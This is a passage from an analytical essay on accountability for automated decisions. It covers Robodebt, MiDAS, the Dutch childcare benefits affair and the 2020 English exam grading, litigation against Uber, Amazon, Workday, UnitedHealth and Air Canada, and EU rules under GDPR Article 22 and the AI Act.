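Of that sum, $475 million is for compensation. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment would be roughly $3,500 after $35 million goes to the firm that funded the lawsuit. Many will choose a fixed payment of $1,750 or $1,000, while others will submit evidence of larger losses. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a partner or relative died, if the debt contributed to the death. The administrators expect to make the last payments by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

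The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which decided in June 2024 not to investigate. Robertson (2025) reviewed that decision in *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*, and an investigation began in April 2025. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, reports that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. The NACC found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it didn't refer either for prosecution because their key admissions to the NACC are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

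The finding against Wilson is a reason to read the Ombudsman's 2017 report cautiously. The Ombudsman was a forum in Bovens's sense, but it could not properly hold the department to account while a senior official was deceiving the Ombudsman.

Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, whom the Royal Commission had referred for knowingly allowing cabinet to be misled. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the outcome clears him of that allegation. But clearing someone of corruption doesn't settle whether they did the job competently, and three months later Beach's judgment still described an "abrogation of ministerial responsibility".

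The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, publication of the rules the software applies, and a body with power to audit such systems. It also recommended that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, according to *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* by Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons why governments build such schemes.

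### MiDAS and the presumption of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It wanted to replace an ageing mainframe, cut costs and catch more fraud. Its contractors included FAST Enterprises, CSG Government Solutions and SAS Institute. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out how, according to the people suing, the system reached a finding of fraud:

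1. MiDAS compared a claimant's file with employers' records and flagged a mismatch. Sometimes it created the mismatch by spreading a quarter's wages evenly over all the weeks in the quarter, including weeks without work.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. One question asked whether they had intentionally given false information.
3. If no answer came within ten days, the system found that the claimant had committed fraud.
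4. The agency demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount.
5. If the claimant didn't appeal in time, the agency could take tax refunds and part of their wages.

Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000 before interest. Robodebt treated silence as agreement with a number, but MiDAS went further and treated it as proof of dishonesty, which a wage record cannot show.

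The error rate is much clearer in Michigan, because the state later reviewed the fraud findings. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), in IEEE Spectrum, reports that the software alone made 40,195 fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false.

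These figures don't show that human involvement halved the error rate, because nobody assigned the cases at random. The cases that reached staff may have differed in other ways, for example because those claimants had replied. An error rate of 44% is also very poor. Staff worked within the same process, with the same questionnaire and the same pressure to find fraud.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and had refunded about $21 million by 2017. The state moved the agency's director to another post that year. Compensation took longer. Grant Bauserman, who lost his tax refunds over a finding that the agency later withdrew, sued in 2015. The state argued that he had missed the deadline, which it counted from the date of the finding. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court counted from the seizure of his money instead, and in 2022 it held that people could claim damages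 from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state then settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. The federal lawsuit had also named contractors and individual officials, but the state paid this settlement.

### A risk model in the Netherlands and a formula in England

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials examined the claims that a model had scored as having the highest risk of error. The tax authority used the model from 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and that officials were not told why a claim had received a high score.

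The worst financial harm came afterwards, from how the authority interpreted the law. A parent who couldn't document part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. Affected parents became entitled to at least €30,000. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021, which one part of the state paid to another.

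In 2020, the government cancelled exams in England because of the pandemic, and teachers submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, wanted to prevent grades from rising. For larger classes, its formula estimated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's past results, and assigned them in rank order. If the formula allotted a school one failing grade in a subject, the lowest-ranked pupil received it, even if the teacher had predicted a pass. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' predicted grades, which helped schools with small classes, many of them private.

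On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils protested, and four days later the government let everyone have the teacher's grade if it was higher. The share of top grades (A or A*) rose from about 28% to 38%. Nobody can say which grades were more accurate, because the pupils never sat the exams. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his post, but the education secretary stayed for another year.

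### What those affected received

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | 2020 exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Unclear letters; full account in 2023 | Accusatory questionnaire; details emerged in court | Staff couldn't explain the scores; parliamentary report in 2020 | Method published on results day |
| Liability | Government settled twice | State settled after a ruling allowed damages | State took on compensation | No compensation scheme |
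| Sanction | Two corruption findings, no prosecutions | Director moved | Cabinet resigned; regulator imposed fines | Two senior officials left |
| Redress | Debts cancelled in 2020; compensation until 2028 | Refunds by 2017; settlement approved in 2024 | Compensation from 2020, over many years | New grades in four days |

Political sanction, redress, liability and explanation did not always occur together. The Dutch cabinet's resignation was the heaviest political sanction, but it didn't get parents their money quickly. English pupils got redress within days, but nobody was found liable. In Australia, explanation came first and increased the liability, because documents from the Royal Commission led to a settlement worth several times the earlier $112 million one.

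Much of the difference in speed probably comes from how visible the errors were. Hundreds of thousands of English pupils got their results on the same morning, and each could compare the formula's grade with a teacher's prediction, which was also available as a replacement. Robodebt letters arrived one at a time, over years, and most recipients couldn't tell whether they owed the money. Murphy notes that many were vulnerable and had far fewer resources than the government they would have had to challenge.

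### The algorithm, the rule and the burden of proof

The lack of a human in the process doesn't seem to fully explain what went wrong with Robodebt, though commentators often blame it. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Raymond Sun, a lawyer who summarised the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." But from July 2015, a year before the software started, staff were processing a first batch of 100,000 cases by hand. Like the software, they didn't ask employers for records and averaged the income of anyone who didn't reply, which was no more lawful when an officer did it.

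Adding human review later didn't end the problem either. From February 2017, the department sent a case to an officer whenever someone disputed part of the assessment, but averaging continued for nearly three more years. The officers could listen to an explanation and correct an employer's name, which helped the people who reached them but not those who never called.

The reversed burden of proof caused more of the harm. The department used to look for evidence before it claimed a debt, but the new process made people find payslips from up to six years earlier to avoid one. If the software had closed every case for which it had no fortnightly figures, the cook would have owed nothing, whether or not an officer was involved. MiDAS had the same flaw because it counted an unanswered questionnaire against the claimant. In the Netherlands, human officials also made parents prove that their claims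 were correct down to small details.

The role of the legal rule differed in each country. In Australia, the law protected the cook, and the department broke it. Under the Dutch rule, as the tax authority and the courts understood it, a small gap in the paperwork led to a ruinous debt, so an algorithm that applied the rule flawlessly would have ruined the same families. England's formula did roughly what its designers intended, which was to hold down grades nationally, and pupils objected to its effect on individuals.

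Automation let the department pursue far more discrepancies without adding any evidence. Investigating a discrepancy had previously taken so much staff time that the department did not pursue most of them. The software also applied the mistake without exception. *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, published by iTnews, reports that the Royal Commission called the system "extremely rigid". A few officers working by hand might have noticed that a debt made no sense and refused to issue it.

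### Systems that never had an inquiry

Inquiries follow failures, so they can't show how often automated systems fail. Suppose one country runs ten automated benefit systems and another runs 500, and two collapse in each. Both would hold two inquiries with equally damning reports, although the failure rates would be 20% and 0.4%. The same selection affects conclusions about causes. Even if every failed system lacked human review, one would need to know how many successful systems also lacked it to judge whether that contributed to the failures.

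Politics also affects which failures get an inquiry. Robodebt's Royal Commission came only after an election brought in a government that had not created the scheme. Small harms, and harms to people who don't complain, may never lead to an inquiry. Human administration also fails. In 2021 Britain's National Audit Office reported that officials had underpaid about 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion in total, largely because staff had to apply complicated rules by hand.

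Audits not prompted by a scandal are better evidence, though few cover systems that decide alone. Sweden's National Audit Office published one in 2020, *Automated decision-making in public administration*. It examined parental benefits, learner driver permits and individual income tax, where software decides many straightforward cases and sends complicated ones to staff. The auditors found that automation had made the work more efficient and decisions more uniform. They also criticised the agencies for weak controls and for doing too little to check whether decisions were right, so the audit, though largely favourable, doesn't provide a reliable error rate.

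## Company cases: drivers, job applicants, patients and customers

Governments rarely hold a public inquiry when a company's software makes a bad decision, so outsiders learn about it mostly from regulators and lawsuits. Much of the information that comes out of a lawsuit is unproven. Only a finding establishes what happened or who is liable. An allegation is one side's account, and in a procedural ruling the judge decides whether a claim can continue, usually assuming early in a case that the claimant's account is true.

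### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software decide alone whether drivers could work. The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data protection regulators. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The suspected fraud included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

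The investigation began after a human rights group took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the suspensions and removals. EU data protection law generally forbids decisions with such serious effects if no person is meaningfully involved. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about how the decisions worked.

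Uber disputes some of these facts. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that staff reviewed these cases before any removal became permanent, and that it had never automated any permanent removals. It also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said it had discontinued the policies years ago.

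Uber's replies are not fully consistent. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* that Uber said it "no longer" removed drivers permanently by automated means alone, which implies that it once did. But that is a journalist's paraphrase, and Uber's denial to Reuters is explicit. Uber's records should show whether anyone looked at a driver's file before a permanent removal, so a court hearing the appeal could settle the point.

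Uber doesn't deny that software imposed the temporary suspensions, but says in its defence that they were short and that drivers could dispute them. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, answered that a person should have looked at these decisions first. If Uber wrongly suspends a driver on Friday and reinstates them on Monday after a human review, the driver has still lost a weekend's fares.

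The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The fine also covers other years and all the temporary suspensions, so dividing it by the 126 drivers, which gives roughly €6.5 million each, overstates the amount per driver. The regulator has not published how many drivers those other years and suspensions affected, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fine is proportionate.

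Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the EDPB published its summary on 8 October 2026. The same French complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024, which Uber is also contesting. The drivers receive none of this money. Six years after the complaint, PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them get their data, is preparing a class action to claim compensation.

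### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber's reviewers

Drivers had already challenged Uber in the Amsterdam courts. In February 2021 the district court ordered the company to reinstate and compensate six drivers, five of them British and one Portuguese. This was a default judgment because Uber had not taken part in the case, so it provides little evidence of how Uber made its decisions.

The same court heard both sides in another case a month later. Uber had permanently removed drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud, and it said members of a specialist risk team had examined their files. The court accepted this and held that the removals were not solely automated.

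In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed that judgment. Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or what qualified them to judge the cases, and nobody had given the drivers a proper hearing. Without such evidence, the court considered the human involvement little more than "a purely symbolic act". It ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions. Later that year the district court found that Uber had not fully complied in two drivers' cases and ordered it to pay more than half a million euros in penalties.

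The regulator says that no person was involved, while the Court of Appeal considered cases in which human review appeared to be nominal. Uber told the regulator that staff examined fraud cases before making a removal permanent, but the Court of Appeal had found that kind of review inadequate in 2023. Uber could still win its appeal by showing that the reviewers did more in other cases.

### Amazon's two descriptions of its warehouse system

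Amazon has given two accounts of whether an automated system fires its warehouse workers. In 2018 its lawyer wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' rights to organise, about a worker Amazon had fired from a Baltimore warehouse. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), the lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" for poor productivity or quality "without input from supervisors". After the technology site The Verge published the letter in 2019, an Amazon spokesperson said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system fired people, and the company said that supervisors could override the system.

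Each description suited its audience. In a dispute over a dismissal, it helps an employer to say that no supervisor had any influence, because that rules out a supervisor acting on a grudge. In a news story about machines firing people, it helps to say that a supervisor was in charge. The letter probably deserves more weight as a description of the normal process, since it was a formal statement from Amazon's lawyer to a government agency. But both descriptions are the company's own statements, not independent findings.

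Both could also be true. A dismissal that needs a supervisor's approval doesn't go ahead unless she acts, while one that she can only override goes ahead unless she stops it. If she never opens the file, the override kind is solely automated, even though she could have stopped it.

Amazon's figures don't show how often supervisors used that power. The company said it had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers at the Baltimore site for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, out of about 2,500. The override would have been a serious check if supervisors had cancelled another 300 dismissals in that time, but would have protected almost nobody if they had cancelled three, unless the system was nearly always right.

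In 2021 Amazon began averaging workers' idle time over a longer period, so that one bad shift would count for less. This may have helped workers more than letting supervisors override the software, because it applied to everyone and didn't depend on a supervisor noticing a problem. California has since passed a law requiring a person to corroborate dismissals that rely mainly on software.

### Mobley v. Workday: can the vendor be liable?

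Uber and Amazon used software on their own workforces, so it was clear which company had to answer for the decisions. This is harder to determine in Derek Mobley's case, because the software vendor and the employers are separate companies. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

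Workday answered that it only supplies software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of Mobley's claim in January 2024 but let him amend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*., that July she rejected his arguments that Workday was an employment agency and had discriminated on purpose. She allowed his disparate impact claims to continue. Disparate impact means that a practice puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

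This distinction matters when software decides, because a company can't defeat a claim of disparate impact by pointing to the lack of a prejudiced motive. In Bigman and colleagues' experiments, that lack did soften people's judgements.

Mobley's case against the vendor rests on the wording of US discrimination law, which covers "any agent" of an employer as well as the employer itself. If an employer delegates part of its hiring to another company, that company can be directly liable. In the central passage of the July 2024 ruling, quoted in *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), Lin wrote that Workday's software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". She also saw nothing in the law that distinguished delegating a task to software from delegating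 it to a person.

Lin found his account plausible enough for the case to continue, but did not find that the software had rejected him. She relied partly on the number and timing of the rejections, some of which had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application. That suggests automation, but an employer could produce the same pattern with a simple rule of its own, such as rejecting anyone who lacks a licence.

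In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 or over opt into the age discrimination claim as a group, called a collective. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that this was a preliminary step with a "low bar". Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period, so the collective could in theory be very large. More than 15,000 people have joined.

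The claims have since grown. On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that Workday must face claims under California law, even from people who neither lived nor applied for jobs in the state, because it allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let a disability claim proceed over "proxy indicators", such as a gap in employment history, that may reveal an illness. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says that the allegations are false and that its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

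Workday also wants an appeals court to consider whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. In April 2026, the two sides finished their written arguments about an immediate appeal, as Mealey's reported in *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026). The age claim was still before Lin in November.

By September the applicants were also seeking a class action, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, described in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In one, Workday opposes the class action, which would cover race, sex, age and disability, and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". In the other, it asks Lin to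 break up the age collective. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

The applicants challenge three Workday features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them, using different data, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday's best argument is that a court would therefore have to examine each job separately to decide whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent. If Lin agrees, most applicants will have no realistic way to sue, because few people would pay for a lawsuit over one rejection.

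Workday also says that the applicants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This shows that many rejections had nothing to do with the features, but it is weak evidence that the features didn't disadvantage older people, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Testing for that disadvantage would require comparing rejection rates by age, and Workday itself says that the data handed over for the case doesn't include applicants' ages.

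So far, then, no court has held Workday or any employer liable in this case, and the applicants have received no compensation.

### UnitedHealth and the promise of a human decision

The lawsuit over nH Predict concerns whether staff or software decided to stop paying for patients' care. UnitedHealth is the largest American health insurer, and many of its customers are older people whose public insurance, Medicare, it manages under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. Its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict to compare patients with past ones and estimate how long they would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital.

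In November 2023, the families of two men who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, although his doctors thought he needed more, and that the family then paid around $150,000 for his care until he died.

The families allege that the software in effect made these decisions. According to their complaint, managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's prediction and disciplined those who did not. If managers applied that target to each patient, staff would have had about five hours' leeway on a predicted stay of 20 days. Staff in that position might be formally allowed to change the outcome, but they would risk their jobs if they did. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide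 on coverage. It says the tool helps staff and families plan care, and its doctors make the decisions under Medicare's rules.

News reports often repeat the families' claim that the software has an error rate of 90%. The families base this figure on appeals, saying that about nine in ten succeed, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals, 18 of them successful, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower than 90%. It could still be high, because many of those who don't appeal are ill or don't know that they can.

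In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. UnitedHealth had told customers in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions about their care. If software made them instead, the company may have broken its contract. Tunheim also let the families sue without first completing Medicare's slow appeals process. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side has to give the other its evidence.

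This theory is unusual because it treats a human decision as something the customer has paid for. The families wouldn't have to prove that nH Predict was biased or inaccurate in general, only that UnitedHealth let it make decisions that the company had promised doctors would make. UnitedHealth could defend itself by showing that its doctors examined each case, because it would then have kept its promise even if some of their decisions were wrong. If the doctors merely signed what the software predicted, the court would have to decide whether that was enough to keep the promise. Tunheim's ruling did not settle that question, find that UnitedHealth had done anything wrong, or award the families any money.

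### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's claim was much smaller, but it ended in a finding. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't allow such claims after travel.

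Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused. A representative later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but offered only a $200 coupon for a future flight. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

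The legal theory was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline pointed out that Moffatt could have followed the link to the correct page, but Rivers saw no reason customers should know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. He awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

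The ruling concerned a false statement by the chatbot. Air Canada's staff refused the refund themselves, knowing what had happened. Their involvement didn't correct the mistake, and the customer got no remedy until someone outside the company ordered a payment. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a company with a different contract or a clear warning beside its chatbot might do better.

Moffatt's one advantage over the other claimants was a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A rejected job applicant has no similar proof, because any score is stored on someone else's computer.

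### When companies say that a human could intervene

| Case | Who had to answer | Legal theory | Stage | What the affected people received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Dutch regulator | Deployer | Unlawful automated decisions; too little information | Finding in 2026, under appeal | Nothing from the fine |
| Uber, Court of Appeal | Deployer | Right to information about automated decisions | Judgment in 2023 | An order for information, later backed by penalties |
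| Workday | Vendor, if the claim succeeds | Disparate impact, as the employers' agent | Procedural rulings; hearing in March 2027 | Nothing yet |
| UnitedHealth | Deployer and its subsidiary, if the claim succeeds | Breach of contract and of good faith | Procedural ruling in 2025 | No award in that ruling |
| Air Canada | Deployer | Negligent misrepresentation | Final decision in 2024 | About 812 Canadian dollars |

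Every finding so far is against a deployer. None of these cases has made an individual employee pay. In the American discrimination cases, this is partly because the federal appeals court that covers California decided in 1993 that supervisors are not personally liable. Workday also relied on that decision, but Lin held that its purpose, protecting individuals with limited means, didn't extend to a software company. Employees can still take the blame inside the company, as Elish warned, and that wouldn't appear in court records.

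Companies have had mixed results with the defence that a person could intervene. It succeeded in the first contested Amsterdam judgment, when the court accepted Uber's description of its risk team. It failed on appeal because the judges wanted to know what the team had done. The Dutch regulator also rejected it, because a review that begins after a driver has lost access to work comes too late. Nobody has tested Amazon's version in a reported ruling, and courts have not yet decided on UnitedHealth's or Workday's.

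Much depends on who has to prove what the human did. The Amsterdam appeal judges expected Uber to show that its human reviews were real, and Uber lost because it hadn't. In the Workday case, the applicants have to show that software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority "there is no evidence" of this. Both companies hold most of the relevant records. Missing records hurt Uber in Amsterdam but may help Workday in California, because there the applicants have the burden of proof. The burden of proof also decided who lost in Robodebt cases when there were no payslips.

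These rulings don't establish whether human review would have led to better decisions. The Court of Appeal didn't have to decide whether the drivers had committed fraud, and Lin has not considered whether recruiters would have hired Mobley without the software. Experiments suggest that a reviewer who sees only the software's output may add little. A company could therefore convince a court that its human review was genuine and still make as many mistakes as before.

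Workday cites employers' power to overrule its software as proof that it decides nothing, but this defence might help the other side. In law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under their control. One objection to calling Workday an agent is that employers can't see how its software reaches a score and so can hardly control it. Chang answers that they keep the right to control it, because they can switch features off, audit the results, override individual recommendations or end the contract. A right to control counts even if the employer rarely uses it. If Lin accepts this reasoning, the employers' power to overrule the software would help to establish that Workday was their agent.

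## What the law requires when a machine decides

The credit card applicant in the first example had a low score because a lender had left out her credit limit. Suppose the bank's software refuses her and nobody looks at her file. Now suppose the bank hires a clerk who confirms every refusal the software makes. Her rights may differ between the two cases, even though the mistake and the result are the same.

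The legal requirements for automated decisions depend largely on where the person affected lives. EU law bans solely automated decisions with serious effects, with some exceptions, while British law permits most of them with safeguards. Canada's federal government requires a person to make its most serious decisions. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons whether a person or a machine made the decision.

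### Europe's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may automate such a decision only if one of three exceptions applies:

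- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

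Article 22 refers to a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, and lawyers disagreed for years about what that meant. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), read it as an opt-out that a person would have to use, so a bank could automate its refusals until a customer objected. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this reading in December 2023, holding that Article 22 bans such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone complains.

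A lender usually relies on the contract exception and then has to show that automation is "necessary", which is hard when a loan officer could have made the same decision. In guidance from 2018, European regulators interpret the word narrowly but accept that volume can matter. Their example is an employer that gets tens of thousands of applications for one job and can't sift them without software.

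The applicant has the same legal rights whether the algorithm decides alone or a clerk approves everything it decides. According to the same guidance, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the applicant may never find out that the clerk had no real part in the decision, because the refusal letter has a person's name on it.

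### When the score is already the decision

The 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had produced the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied information to lenders.

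If the court had accepted that argument, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA said it hadn't made the decision, and the lender, which had, didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

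This test depends on what happens to applicants, whether or not the lender employs a clerk. It could also make a vendor responsible for decisions that its customers formally make. Workday is resisting similar responsibility under American law. But the court set no numerical threshold for "strongly". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants probably meets the test. One that refuses 60 and lends to the other 40 after reading their bank statements is harder to classify.

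### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025, the same court decided what a company must explain under the GDPR, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, rated her a poor risk.

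It held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, concisely and in terms she can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The company may be able to comply by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

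That kind of explanation would work well for the credit card applicant. If the bank told her it would have approved her application had she been using 18% of her available credit instead of 90%, she would know at once that something was wrong, because 18% is the true figure. A full list of the scorecard's weights would be more complete, but she could easily read it without noticing the mistake.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

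The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would change Article 22 in two ways, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The article would list the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of describing a right not to be subject to them. The contract exception would also apply even if a person could have made the decision.

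EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the first change turns a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two are logically equivalent, since "banned unless A, B or C" and "allowed only if A, B or C" cover the same cases. But courts and regulators might read them differently, because they tend to interpret exceptions to a ban narrowly. EDRi's objection to the second change is stronger. A refused applicant can currently argue that the bank didn't need to automate because it had loan officers, and the proposal would remove that argument.

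The EU's member states have resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that governments negotiating in the Council of the EU had dropped the change to the article's structure. The Council's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. It moved the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but isn't binding. The recital adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

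Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticises the draft from the other side. He considers the clarification about contracts the most useful part of the Commission's changes to Article 22 and regrets that it would not be binding. The draft also asks the EDPB, the board of data protection regulators, to write guidelines on the criteria for these decisions. He complains that such guidelines shape much of enforcement in practice, yet courts generally won't review them. So a lender that disagreed with the board about what "necessary" means might have to wait for a regulator to act against it before a judge could settle the matter.

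The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, and its wording may differ from the May draft. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. A joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Talks between the governments and the Parliament can't start until the Parliament has voted, and the present Article 22 applies in the meantime.

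### The AI Act's duties of oversight and explanation

The EU's AI Act covers some of what Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding on public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

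The Act's oversight rules are about whether someone can step in, and they don't require a person to decide each case. A bank could comply with Article 14 and still let software refuse applicants, as long as it also met the GDPR's conditions.

Article 86 is more useful to the refused applicant. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision seriously affects her, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies whether or not a human took part, so it covers a refusal by software alone, one that a clerk approved without checking, and one by a loan officer who gave weight to the score.

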